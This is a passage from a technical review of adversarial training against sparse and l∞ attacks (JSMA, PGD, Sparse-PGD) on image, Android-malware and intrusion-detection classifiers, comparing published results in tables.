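where δ is the largest FOSC that the attack leaves, and A and B depend on the network and data. Longer training shrinks the first term but not the second, so a weak attack limits the result however long training lasts. The proof assumes that the loss has a single rounded peak within the permitted range. Real networks, whose loss has many separate peaks, don't meet this assumption. The bound supports the idea of a strong attack late in training, but it guarantees nothing for an actual network.

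Starting with a weak attack does not always help. On ImageNet, Kurakin and colleagues trained on normal images alone for the first 10,000 to 40,000 of about 150,000 steps. The longer delays lowered accuracy by up to 4% on adversarial images with large changes. They used no adversarial examples during the delay and a single-step attack after it, so the two results do not necessarily conflict. Gupta and colleagues' delayed start did help on CIFAR-10, but they switched to PGD afterwards.

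### The best recent score on CIFAR-10

PGD was still the strongest inner attack in Pan and Yao's 2026 benchmark, but only narrowly. With weight averaging, PGD training reached 50.5% accuracy under AutoAttack. That is nearly five points above the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues reported in 2017 under 20-step PGD, which is an easier test. A network larger than the benchmark's ResNet-18 could well score higher on CIFAR-10.

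## What happens when a network is trained on JSMA examples?

Pang and colleagues used JSMA only for testing in 2018, but other researchers have trained networks on its examples. On MNIST, this training made JSMA succeed less often and change more pixels, but the attack still reached its target class more than three quarters of the time. There is little evidence on whether such training also protects against FGSM or BIM. Networks trained on examples within an l∞ limit can be vulnerable to attacks that change only a few pixels.

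### 20,000 extra digits

Combey and colleagues ran the most direct experiment. They used JSMA to make 20,000 adversarial digits, 2,000 per class, altering less than 14.5% of the pixels in each, and added them to MNIST's 60,000 normal training images. They built two more training sets in the same way using their own variants of the attack: WJSMA, which weights the other classes by their probabilities, and TJSMA, which also favours pixels with more room to brighten. The adversarial examples were generated offline and made up a quarter of each training set. They then trained a separate network on each set.

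The extra digits hardly affected accuracy on normal test images, which was roughly 99.3% for the new networks and 99.49% for the original one.

Combey and colleagues attacked each new network afresh. For every test image the network classified correctly, they ran each attack nine times, once for each wrong class. The table gives the percentage of attacks that reached their target class and, in brackets, the average number of pixels changed by successful attacks.

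| Training set | JSMA | WJSMA | TJSMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal images only | 87.3 (44.6) | 97.0 (38.1) | 98.7 (35.5) |
| With JSMA examples | 77.9 (54.5) | 84.8 (52.7) | 85.1 (52.8) |
| With WJSMA examples | 77.6 (56.3) | 90.1 (52.7) | 92.0 (52.2) |
| With TJSMA examples | 76.4 (54.3) | 86.2 (54.2) | 87.4 (54.5) |

Combey and colleagues describe the effect as a drop of about 8 points in attack success and a rise of about 26% in the number of iterations. Their table shows a somewhat larger effect, with an average drop of 10 points and an average rise of 38% in pixels changed. The true rise may be larger still, because the averages leave out failed attacks, which tend to be on the most resistant images.

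JSMA is a weaker attack than WJSMA and TJSMA, but training on it gave the best protection against both. Combey and colleagues trained only one network on each set, so the two-point gap between the JSMA and TJSMA networks under TJSMA could be chance. The seven-point gap between the JSMA and WJSMA networks is less likely to be chance.

These success rates understate how vulnerable the networks remain, because an attacker who wants any wrong answer can try all nine wrong classes on each image. TJSMA reached an average of 7.7 of the nine against the JSMA-trained network, compared with 8.9 against the original network. Only 14.9% of the attacks on the JSMA-trained network failed, so at most 14.9% of the images withstood all nine. The same bound for the original network is 1.3%. Training on JSMA examples therefore helped, but robust accuracy within the 112-pixel limit was still very low.

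The experiment is also a mild form of adversarial training, because the network saw at most one fixed adversarial version of about a third of the images. Combey and colleagues' results don't show how much online JSMA training would achieve.

### Malware, where changes are naturally sparse

Some kinds of data don't allow the small changes that FGSM makes. Grosse, Papernot and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification*, trained networks to recognise malicious Android apps. They described each app by a long list of zeros and ones, where a one means that the app has a certain feature, such as internet access. An attacker can add a feature by changing a zero to a one, but can't make a smaller change.

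Grosse and colleagues adapted JSMA to this setting. They allowed the attack only to add features, and only through entries in the app's manifest, a file that declares the app's components and permissions. This restriction keeps the malicious code working.

1. Compute how much each feature would raise the probability of the class "benign".
2. Among the features that the app lacks and the attacker may add, choose the one with the largest effect.
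3. Stop with a failure if that effect is not positive. Otherwise add the feature.
4. Repeat until the network classifies the app as benign or the attack reaches its limit on added features.

This is simpler than the original JSMA. As in any version that uses probabilities, the saliency map's two conditions become one, and each round needs only one gradient.

The data came from DREBIN, a collection of more than 120,000 apps, over 5,000 of them malware. The classifier reached up to 97% accuracy, and the attack made it classify up to 85% of the malicious apps as benign. Retraining on adversarial apps made most networks more resistant, but the result depended noticeably on the retraining settings. Defensive distillation helped only a little. Reducing the number of features did not help and sometimes made the attack easier.

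### Intrusion detection

Haroon and Ali (2022), in *Adversarial Training Against Adversarial Attacks for Machine Learning-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, trained classifiers on JSMA and FGSM examples and tested each set of classifiers under both attacks. The classifiers label records of network traffic as normal or as one of several types of intrusion. Haroon and Ali made the adversarial records using a small neural network, then used them on six other kinds of classifier, including decision trees and logistic regression.

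The table gives accuracy in percent on NSL-KDD, one of the study's three datasets. It leaves out the sixth classifier, naive Bayes. The reported accuracy of naive Bayes is exactly 46.6% in eight of nine tests, even though another measure of its performance varies widely.

| Classifier | JSMA, no adversarial training | JSMA, trained on JSMA | JSMA, trained on FGSM | FGSM, no adversarial training | FGSM, trained on FGSM | FGSM, trained on JSMA |
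|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 44.8 | 100.0 | 46.6 | 50.9 | 99.8 | 14.3 |
| Random forest | 44.8 | 99.9 | 45.0 | 54.3 | 99.7 | 34.2 |
| Support vector machine | 57.9 | 83.3 | 53.6 | 19.6 | 91.2 | 15.5 |
| Nearest neighbours | 57.8 | 99.6 | 57.0 | 77.8 | 98.0 | 78.7 |
| Logistic regression | 31.5 | 97.4 | 60.1 | 26.1 | 94.6 | 14.5 |

The near-perfect scores on attacks used in training are suspiciously high. After JSMA training, the decision tree classified 100.0% of the altered records correctly but only 79.0% of the unaltered ones. Haroon and Ali describe making adversarial examples from the test set, so the same altered records may have been in both training and testing, and a decision tree can memorise them. Label leaking is another possible explanation.

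Every test used examples made on the original neural network, not new ones made against the retrained classifiers, because JSMA needs gradients and a decision tree has none. The high scores therefore show that the classifiers learned to recognise those examples, but not that an attack aimed at the retrained classifiers would fail.

The cross-tests, which train on one attack and test on the other, are more informative because memorising one attack's examples does not directly help with the other's. On NSL-KDD, JSMA training lowered accuracy under FGSM for four of the five classifiers, including a 37-point drop for the decision tree. FGSM training made little difference to accuracy under JSMA, except for logistic regression, which gained 29 points.

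This pattern does not hold on the other two datasets. On UNSW-NB15, JSMA training raised the decision tree's accuracy under FGSM from 21.9% to 38.8%, and FGSM training raised its accuracy under JSMA from 7.3% to 44.9%. On CICIDS17, JSMA training raised accuracy by at most 1.5 points, even under JSMA. Accuracy is also a poor measure on CICIDS17. The support vector machine had an accuracy of about 80% but a very low class-averaged F1 score, as would happen if it labelled nearly all traffic as normal.

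Training on several attacks may protect better against attacks not used in training. Haroon and Ali report that in 2019 Martins and colleagues trained classifiers on three of four attacks (FGSM, JSMA, DeepFool and Carlini and Wagner's) and tested them on the fourth. Without adversarial training, the attacks reduced the area under the curve, a measure of how well a classifier separates two classes, by 13% on NSL-KDD and 40% on CICIDS17. With adversarial training, the reductions were 4% and 18%.

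### Why protection may not carry over

A linear classifier shows why robustness to faint noise and robustness to a few large changes can conflict. Suppose its score for the correct class exceeds the score for the wrong one by a margin of 2, and each pixel can lower the margin by its weight times the change. The most that an attack can take away is then

l∞ limit of ε: ε · (|w₁| + … + |wₙ|)

l0 limit of k pixels: the sum of the k largest |wᵢ|

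if every pixel has room to move by ε in the first case and by 1, the full brightness range, in the second.

Now compare two classifiers that have the same margin of 2 on an image of 100 pixels.

| Classifier | Sum of weights | Margin lost at ε = 0.3 | Pixels needed to fool it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 pixels with weight 0.1 | 10 | 3.0 | 21 |
| 4 pixels with weight 1, the rest 0 | 4 | 1.2 | 3 |

Faint noise fools the classifier that spreads its reliance over many pixels, but this classifier withstands complete changes to up to 20 pixels. The classifier that relies on few pixels withstands the noise, but completely changing three pixels fools it. Training against an l∞ attack favours reliance on few pixels because the attack exploits the sum of all the weights. A sparse attack exploits the largest weights, so training against it favours spreading reliance over many pixels.

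In *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018) trained a linear classifier to tell images of 3s from 7s using FGSM examples at ε = 0.25. It classified about 96% of normal images correctly and 71% under FGSM, and most of its weights were zero late in training. Setting about 20 pixels to full brightness reduced its accuracy to chance or below. A classifier without adversarial training withstood the same change but failed under FGSM.

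That comparison favours the undefended classifier. Galloway and colleagues chose which pixels to change by looking at the weights of two other classifiers, the FGSM-trained one and one trained with a penalty on the sum of its weights. They did not test the undefended classifier on pixels chosen for its own weights, so it may be less robust to sparse changes than it appears here.

Their preferred alternative is weight decay, which penalises the squares of the weights and so discourages a few very large ones. A linear classifier trained this way was reasonably robust to both attacks without training on examples of either. Its accuracy under FGSM at ε = 0.25 was 41%, 30 points below that of the classifier trained for that attack.

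### MNIST networks trained within an l∞ limit

The PGD-trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues has a similar weakness. Galloway and colleagues cite several changes that make it perform worse than an equivalent undefended network. One, which they credit to Tramèr and colleagues, is flipping five random pixels. That is less than 1% of the image, and choosing the pixels requires no gradient.

The network may have learned something like the rounding that Tramèr and colleagues tested, which removes faint noise but does not restore a pixel flipped from black to white.

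Gradient-based attacks that favour sparse changes also work against the network trained by Mądry and colleagues. In *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples*, Sharma and Chen (2017) used EAD, an attack that pushes most pixel changes to zero by keeping the l1 distance (the sum of the absolute changes to all pixels) small. They made their examples on other networks and transferred them to this one. Galloway and colleagues report that these examples fooled the network more often than the attacks Mądry and colleagues had considered.

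### JSMA on a PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network

Galloway and colleagues used JSMA to attack the wide ResNet that Mądry and colleagues had trained on PGD examples at 8 grey levels. For comparison, they also attacked a four-layer network that they had trained for 250 epochs with weight decay, using adversarial examples after the first 50. They targeted all nine wrong classes for each of ten images. The table shows how often JSMA reached the target class, depending on how many of the 3,072 colour values it could change.

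| Limit on values changed | PGD-trained wide Resnet (%) | Small network with weight decay (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 33 | 20 |
| 2% | 58 | 52 |
| 3% | 81 | 69 |
| 4% | 86 | 81 |
| 5% | 89 | 88 |

The small network did better at every limit, but ten images are too few to measure the differences precisely. With 100 images and a limit of 1%, JSMA succeeded nearly as often against the small network (26.9%) as against the PGD-trained one (28.4%).

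Galloway and colleagues did not test JSMA on a wide Resnet without adversarial training, so their table doesn't show how much PGD training helped. Combey and colleagues' results allow a rough comparison. On their undefended CIFAR-10 network, JSMA reached its target 84.9% of the time when it could change 3.7% of the values. On Galloway and colleagues' PGD-trained network, the rate was 81% at a limit of 3% and 86% at 4%. The networks differ in size and design, but these results show no sign that PGD training protected against JSMA.

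PGD training did help against a weaker kind of sparse change. When Galloway and colleagues swapped 26% of the pixel values at random, the PGD-trained wide Resnet classified 31.7% of the images correctly, against 15.4% for the same architecture trained normally. The small network with weight decay scored 63.1%. Random swaps don't target a network's weak points, so this result is better evidence of tolerance to noise than of robustness to JSMA.

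### Partial transfer between closer distances

Robustness carries over better between attacks that measure change in more similar ways. In *EAD*, Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2017) compared training on their l1 attack with training on Carlini and Wagner's attack, which minimises Euclidean distance. They attacked each of 1,000 MNIST training images towards all nine wrong classes and added the 9,000 results to the training set. When they reran the attacks on the retrained networks, both still succeeded every time. Neither attack has a fixed limit on how much it can change an image, so the useful measure of robustness is how much change it needed to succeed.

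| Training set | l1 distance needed by EAD | Euclidean distance needed by Carlini and Wagner's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Normal images only | 14.1 | 1.97 |
| With EAD examples | 17.0 | 2.47 |
| With Carlini and Wagner examples | 15.5 | 2.47 |
| With both | 16.8 | 2.51 |

Training on EAD examples meant that Carlini and Wagner's attack needed a 25% larger change, the same increase as training on that attack's own examples. EAD needed a 21% larger change after training on its own examples, but only a 10% larger one after training on Carlini and Wagner's. On this evidence, EAD, the sparser attack, was the better source of training examples, and combining the two added little. Neither attack works within an l∞ limit, so the result does not settle whether JSMA training would help against BIM.

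### Which pairings have researchers tested?

None of the studies discussed here trained the same network separately on FGSM, BIM, ILCM and JSMA examples and then ran all four attacks afresh on each trained network, as a full comparison would require. The table combines their results, which come from different networks and settings. A dash marks a pairing of training attack and test attack that none of them tested.

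| Trained on | Tested under FGSM | Tested under BIM or PGD | Tested under ILCM | Tested under JSMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | MNIST, CIFAR-10 | MNIST, CIFAR-10 | – | network traffic, old examples only |
| BIM or PGD | MNIST, CIFAR-10 | MNIST, CIFAR-10 | MNIST, target class not stated | CIFAR-10 |
| ILCM | – | – | MNIST, CIFAR-10 | – |
| JSMA | network traffic, old examples only | – | – | MNIST |

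Haroon and Ali list one study, from 2021, that trained an intrusion detector on FGSM, BIM, DeepFool and JSMA examples together. Training on a mixture like this may be a good defence, but it cannot isolate the effect of each attack's examples.

The evidence on JSMA as an inner attack on images is therefore a single MNIST experiment with stored examples. The most useful addition would be to run PGD on Combey and colleagues' JSMA-trained network. This would take only minutes on MNIST and would show whether training on large changes to a few pixels gives any protection against small changes to many pixels.

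## Can attacks that change few pixels be made cheap enough for training?

An attack other than JSMA has made it practical to train on sparse examples, which change few pixels. Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025), in *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*, trained a CIFAR-10 network on such examples in 50 minutes on one graphics processor. The network classified 63.0% of test images correctly when the attacker could change any 20 of the 1,024 pixels. Improvements to JSMA itself have brought smaller speedups, mostly a factor of two or less.

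### Shorter searches and better saliency maps

*ADVERSARIAL-PLAYGROUND* (Norton and Qi, 2017) describes a website that makes adversarial digits on demand. The original JSMA was too slow for this, so the paper introduces a faster version, FJSMA, which shortens the search for the best pair of pixels. FJSMA ranks the pixels by α, their effect on the target class, and scores only pairs that include at least one of the top k. For n pixels, that is about k · n pairs instead of n²/2. On the toy classifier with target class 2 and k = 1, FJSMA scores only the three pairs that contain pixel 1 and finds the same pair as the full search, pixels 1 and 4.

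This shortcut can miss the best pair with logits but not with probabilities, because with probabilities the best pair is always the two pixels with the highest α.

On the MNIST test images, FJSMA fooled the network about as often as JSMA and ran almost twice as fast. Changing k had little effect on FJSMA's running time, so the pair search probably took up little of it. Norton and Qi suspect this is because MNIST images are so small.

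WJSMA and TJSMA, the two variants by Combey and colleagues, keep the full search but choose pixels better, so they need fewer rounds. WJSMA uses the probability-weighted map from the worked example, and TJSMA also multiplies both parts of the score by the room the pixel has left to brighten:

αᵢ = (1 − xᵢ) · ∂Zₜ/∂xᵢ

βᵢ = (1 − xᵢ) · Σⱼ≠ₜ Fⱼ · ∂Zⱼ/∂xᵢ

The score is α · |β|, and both factors are proportional to the pixel's room to brighten, so the score is proportional to the square of that room. If two pixels have the same derivatives but brightnesses of 0.1 and 0.9, the first scores 81 times as high as the second.

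On CIFAR-10, WJSMA reached its target 95.0% of the time and TJSMA 97.0%, about 10 and 12 percentage points higher than JSMA. Successful attacks changed an average of 38.8 values with WJSMA and 37.5 with TJSMA, compared with 46.1 with JSMA. The gains on MNIST were similar. The time saved is modest. If failed attacks run to the limit, the average attack on MNIST takes about 18 rounds with TJSMA and 27 with JSMA, which roughly accounts for the measured speed-up of 1.41.

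Carlini and Wagner's l0 attack uses a more thorough search. On 100 CIFAR-10 images, it succeeded 99.9% of the time and changed only 25 values on average, but it took about an hour and a half to generate nine examples, compared with 100 seconds for WJSMA or TJSMA.

### Dropping the target class

Adversarial training only needs examples that the network misclassifies, so aiming for a particular class is unnecessary. Wiyatno and Xu propose a non-targeted JSMA that lowers the output of the true class instead of raising that of a target class. On undefended networks, the version that brightens pixels and uses logits changed 20.0 pixels on MNIST and 22.6 on CIFAR-10, compared with 52.0 and 42.2 for the targeted version.

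When it used probabilities, the non-targeted attack changed 18.8 pixels on MNIST and 18.6 on CIFAR-10, which is about nine rounds of two pixels each. This version also needs only one gradient per round, because its score reduces to the square of the change in the true class's probability. The best pair is therefore the two pixels where brightening raises the ordinary training loss fastest. An efficient program would need about as many backward passes as 10-step PGD, although a robust network would probably require more rounds. None of the studies discussed here used this version for training.

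Combey and colleagues added their Taylor weighting to a non-targeted attack and tested it on GTSRB, a set of traffic-sign photographs. The weighted attack took 660 seconds for 1,000 images, compared with 3,604 seconds for the unweighted one. Counting rounds as before gives an expected speed-up of only about 1.5 times, so most of the difference must have another cause, possibly an inefficiency in their own reimplementation of the unweighted attack.

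### Predicting the map instead of computing it

In *ASP*, Yu, Dong and Chen (2018) avoid computing gradients for each image. They reason that turning a 3 into an 8 requires similar changes whichever 3 the attacker starts from.

1. Compute saliency maps for many training images, for every pair of true class and wrong class.
2. Use linear regression to summarise the maps for each pair as one general pattern. Ten classes give 90 patterns.
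3. To attack a new image, look up the pattern and change the highest-ranked pixels by a fixed amount.
4. If the classifier is still correct, change ten more pixels and try again.

Only the check in the last step uses the network, and it needs just a forward pass. ASP took 0.44 seconds for 1,000 MNIST images and 2.1 seconds for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, compared with 0.94 and 3.4 seconds for FGSM on the same processor. These times apparently exclude building the patterns.

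ASP is faster but changes more pixels. On MNIST, it changed 21.7% of them, or about 170, while TJSMA changed about 36. On CIFAR-10, ASP needed to change 20% to 30% of the pixels to reach a success rate of 85%.

Training on ASP examples raised MNIST accuracy under ASP from 1.7% to 45.9%. Yu and colleagues report a rise from 0.8% to 52.3% for BIM and from 7.4% to 96.5% for FGSM, but these tests differ in difficulty, as in the 2018 comparison. ASP also seems prone to label leaking, because its pattern depends on the true class and there are only 90 patterns. The moderate accuracy after training suggests that the network did not learn to infer the class from them reliably.

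### Projected gradient attacks

A more radical change is to stop choosing pixels one pair at a time. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*, adapt PGD to an l0 limit. Their attack, PGD₀, takes a gradient step on the whole image and then moves to the nearest image that meets the limit, essentially by keeping the k largest changes and undoing the rest. They intended it for adversarial training as well as testing. The same approach works with an l0 and an l∞ limit together, which keeps the changes both few and faint.

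PGD₀ is fast but easily gets stuck. A pixel outside the current selection gets in only if a single step changes it more than one of the selected pixels. Zhong and Liu (2024), in *Sparse-PGD*, separate the two decisions by writing the change as a product,

δ = p · m,

where p holds a possible change for every pixel and m is a mask with a 1 for each selected pixel and a 0 for the rest. Because a mask of zeros and ones has no useful gradient, the attack also keeps a continuous score s for each pixel and selects the k pixels with the highest scores. One backward pass gives G, the gradient of the loss with respect to δ, and G updates both parts:

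p ← clip(p + a · sign(G · m))

s ← s + b · v/‖v‖, where v = G · p · σ′(s)

Here a and b are step sizes, clip keeps the image valid, and σ′ is the slope of the sigmoid function, which maps scores to values between 0 and 1. The first line is the usual gradient-sign step. The second line raises the score of every pixel whose stored change would increase the loss, including pixels that the mask currently leaves out.

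The toy classifier shows how the mask can switch from one pixel to another. Suppose the limit is one pixel, b is 1, and p is (0.5, −0.4, 0.5, −0.5), the largest valid change to each pixel in FGSM's direction. The scores start at (0.1, 0, 0, 0), so the mask selects pixel 1. The altered image, (1, 0.4, 0.5, 0.5), has logits 2.3, 2.1 and −1.0, so the classifier is still correct. The gradient there is (0.40, −1.36, 0.48, −0.50), and multiplying it by p gives (0.20, 0.55, 0.24, 0.25). After the update the scores are (0.40, 0.81, 0.36, 0.37), so the mask drops pixel 1 and selects pixel 2. Setting pixel 2 to 0 makes the classifier predict class 2. JSMA could not have switched pixels, because it never reverses a change.

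The first update rule gives new values only to selected pixels. A second version of the attack replaces m with σ(s) in that rule, so every value in p keeps improving. If the mask stays the same for three steps in a row, the attack draws new scores at random.

Sparse-PGD handles batches much better than the original JSMA. Each step consists of one forward pass, one backward pass and a selection of the k highest scores, and can run on every image in the batch at once. Sparse-PGD also needs no table of pixel pairs, so larger batches fit in memory.

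### Twenty-step training

For training, Zhong and Liu run Sparse-PGD for 20 steps and pick one of its two versions at random for each batch. They let the attack change more pixels in training than in testing (120 and 20 on CIFAR-10) and redraw the scores after ten steps without a change. They also combine the attack with TRADES, a method that trains on normal images and adds a penalty when the network's outputs differ between normal and attacked images.

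The table gives the percentage of CIFAR-10 images classified correctly when the attacker can change 20 pixels. Sparse-RS is a random search that uses no gradients. Sparse-AutoAttack runs both versions of Sparse-PGD and then Sparse-RS, and an image counts as correct only if all three attacks fail on it.

| Trained on | Normal images | PGD₀ | Sparse-PGD, stronger version | Sparse-RS | Sparse-AutoAttack |
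|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal images only | 93.9 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| l∞ examples, best of four | 84.6 | 21.4 | 9.1 | 8.5 | 6.7 |
| l1 examples, better of two | 80.7 | 39.8 | 17.9 | 25.0 | 16.9 |
| PGD₀ | 77.5 | 56.0 | 9.9 | 2.9 | 2.4 |
| Sparse-PGD | 84.5 | 78.0 | 75.3 | 36.2 | 36.2 |
| Sparse-PGD with TRADES | 89.8 | 86.1 | 81.7 | 61.8 | 61.7 |

Training on an l∞ attack gives little protection against sparse changes, which agrees with the smaller JSMA tests on PGD-trained networks. The PGD₀ row shows that training on a weak sparse attack is not enough either. The network trained on PGD₀ withstood that attack on 56.0% of images but withstood random search on almost none.

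Training on Sparse-PGD does much better, but it also makes Sparse-PGD a poor test of the resulting network. Without TRADES, the network scored 75.3% under Sparse-PGD and 36.2% under random search. A follow-up paper, *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026), helps explain the gap by measuring how well gradients predict the effect of changing a pixel. On both networks trained with Sparse-PGD, the correlation between predicted and actual effects was negative, so the gradient was misleading.

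The follow-up's own attack, GRS, uses gradients to pick candidate pixel swaps but keeps a swap only if it brings the image closer to misclassification. It lowered the TRADES network's accuracy from 61.3% to 58.0% on 2,000 test images. The network without TRADES dropped from 35.2% to 34.8%, which could be due to chance. The earlier scores were therefore slightly too high, but most of the robustness remained under the stronger attack.

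### Why does one-step sparse training collapse?

Twenty steps per batch still takes a lot of compute, so Zhong and colleagues tried using one step. Robust accuracy fell from 36.2% to 0.0% without TRADES, and from 61.7% to 31.0% with it.

This resembles the catastrophic overfitting of FGSM training but has a different cause. Under an l∞ limit, the single step often goes too far, and a shorter step in the same direction would fool the network. The researchers tested whether this also happens here by applying only part of each one-step change. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 for three networks trained without TRADES.

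| Pixels allowed in training | No change | 10% of the change | 20% | 40% | Full change | Sparse-AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 77.5 | 69.8 | 69.1 | 80.4 | 90.4 | 0.0 |
| 40 | 70.2 | 63.1 | 64.3 | 79.8 | 89.6 | 0.0 |
| 120 | 32.5 | 26.5 | 24.5 | 41.5 | 67.6 | 0.0 |

Shrinking the change lowers accuracy by at most about eight points, while Sparse-AutoAttack fools the networks every time. Its successful changes are mostly to pixels that the single step didn't choose, so the single step fails because it picks the wrong pixels. Remedies that work for FGSM, such as a random start, GradAlign or an adaptive step size, are therefore not enough here. They improve the size or direction of a change to every pixel, but they don't solve the problem of which few pixels to change.

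All three networks also classify fully altered images more accurately than normal ones. This is the warning sign of label leaking, although Zhong and colleagues do not describe it that way.

It is difficult to choose which pixels to change from one gradient, because a gradient describes the effect of a tiny change to a pixel, whereas a sparse attack may move that pixel across the whole brightness range. In the GRS study, the correlation between the predicted and actual effect of adding a pixel to the attack was only 0.10 to 0.28 on nine robust CIFAR-10 networks. A single-step attack also cannot correct a bad choice later, as a multi-step attack can.

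Letting the attack change more pixels during training makes it more likely that some of them are good choices. But accuracy on normal images fell from 77.5% with 20 pixels to 32.5% with 120, as the table shows. This accuracy also fluctuated wildly during training, which led Zhong and colleagues to examine the loss surface.

### A rougher loss surface

The surface that matters here is the adversarial loss as a function of the weights, because training moves across it. Suppose that θ₁ and θ₂ are two nearby settings of the weights, and that δ₁ and δ₂ are the worst permitted changes to an image under each. Zhong and colleagues prove that the gradients of the adversarial loss at the two settings differ by at most

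A · ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ + B · ‖δ₁ − δ₂‖ + 4C,

where A, B and C depend on the network. The first term vanishes as the two settings approach each other, but the second need not. A tiny weight update can make a completely different set of pixels the worst one to change, and the gradient may then jump.

Two sparse changes to an image can be much further apart than two changes within an l∞ limit. On CIFAR-10, with colour values scaled from 0 to 1, two changes within an l∞ limit of 8 grey levels are at most 3.5 apart in Euclidean distance. Two changes to 120 pixels each, or 360 colour values, can be up to 26.8 apart because they can involve entirely different pixels.

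This is an upper bound, so it does not prove that the loss surface is rough in practice. To test that, the researchers measured the curvature of the loss by estimating the largest eigenvalues of its Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. The curvature was greater for sparse training than for l1, l2 or l∞ training, even when the attack could change only one pixel. The comparison isn't entirely even, because they trained the l∞ network with GradAlign, which is designed to keep gradients aligned, and only the sparse network had collapsed.

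A second experiment supports the link between roughness and collapse. The 20-step training normally stops attacking an image once the network misclassifies it. Without this rule, the gradients became much larger and even 20-step training collapsed.

### Soft labels and the trade-off loss

Zhong and colleagues use two techniques to smooth the surface. An ordinary label gives the correct class a probability of 1 and every other class 0. A soft label spreads some of the probability over the other classes, which lowers their bound on how fast the loss can change with the weights. The researchers obtain soft labels in two ways:

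- Self-adaptive training replaces each label with a running average of the network's earlier predictions for that image.
- TRADES uses the network's current prediction for the normal image as the label for the attacked one.

The trade-off loss mixes the losses on normal and attacked images:

(1 − w) · L(x) + w · L(x + δ)

This changes the last two terms of the earlier bound to w · B · ‖δ₁ − δ₂‖ + 2(1 + w) · C. With w = 0.5, the term for jumps between sets of pixels is half as large. A smaller w makes the surface even smoother but trains the network less strongly to be robust.

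The table gives accuracy under Sparse-AutoAttack after 100 epochs of one-step training on CIFAR-10. TRADES already includes a soft label and a trade-off loss. Its matching attack maximises the difference in outputs that TRADES penalises, whereas the usual attack maximises cross-entropy loss.

| Added technique | Ordinary loss | Trade-off loss | TRADES, usual attack | TRADES, matching attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
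| None | 0.0 | 2.6 | 31.0 | 55.4 |
| N-FGSM noise | 0.3 | 17.5 | 46.9 | 55.9 |
| Self-adaptive training | 29.3 | 30.3 | 61.4 | 59.4 |
| Both | 43.8 | 39.2 | 63.0 | 62.6 |

Soft labels improve accuracy more than the trade-off loss does. Self-adaptive training alone raised accuracy from zero to 29.3%, while training with the trade-off loss alone still collapsed. When self-adaptive training and random noise were both added, the plain trade-off loss did slightly worse than the ordinary loss. The noise alters random pixels before the attack, which may help by exposing the network to more locations.

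The best combination, TRADES with the usual attack and both additions, is called Fast-LS-l0.

### One step compared with twenty

The next table compares Fast-LS-l0 with 20-step training on one RTX 6000 Ada processor. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the attacker can change 200 pixels. Robust accuracy is again measured under Sparse-AutoAttack.

| Training | Steps | CIFAR-10, normal (%) | CIFAR-10, robust (%) | CIFAR-10, time | ImageNet-100, robust (%) | ImageNet-100, time |
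|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse-PGD | 20 | 84.5 | 36.2 | 5 h 16 min | 61.2 | 325 h |
| With TRADES | 20 | 89.8 | 61.7 | 5 h 30 min | 75.8 | 359 h |
| With TRADES and both additions | 20 | 82.2 | 65.5 | 5 h 22 min | 77.8 | 360 h |
| Fast-LS-l0 | 1 | 82.5 | 63.0 | 50 min | 72.4 | 44 h |

On CIFAR-10, the one-step method comes within 2.5 points of the best 20-step result in less than a sixth of the time. On ImageNet-100, the gap is 5.4 points and the method takes about an eighth of the time. The main loss is on normal CIFAR-10 images, where Fast-LS-l0 is seven points less accurate than 20-step TRADES without the additions.

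Smoothing also seems to make the gradients more reliable. The Fast-LS-l0 network scored 67.2% under the stronger version of Sparse-PGD and 65.4% under random search, a gap of less than two points, compared with 39 points for plain 20-step training. But the GRS study did not include attacks on this network, so the network's 63.0% could still be a few points too high.

### Does this answer the 2018 objection?

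The 50-minute run shows that sparse attacks need not be too slow for training. It processed five million images, if each epoch covered the full training set, so the attack and the weight update together took about 0.6 milliseconds per image. Pang and colleagues left JSMA out because one example took about 5 seconds, and at that speed five million examples would take 289 days. Newer hardware accounts for part of the difference, but most of it must come from replacing a long search with a single gradient step.

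Whether JSMA itself can be made fast enough for training is still an open question. Sparse-PGD differs from JSMA in that it can brighten or darken any pixel, aims at no particular class and can undo its choices. JSMA usually stops as soon as it succeeds, so its examples tend to lie just past the boundary between two classes, whereas one-step training uses whatever change the single step produces. Networks trained on the two attacks could therefore differ in robustness.

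Neither Zhong and Liu nor Zhong and colleagues tested networks against JSMA in their CIFAR-10 comparisons. Both tested the sparse-trained networks only under sparse attacks, so their results do not show how these networks would perform under FGSM, BIM or ILCM.
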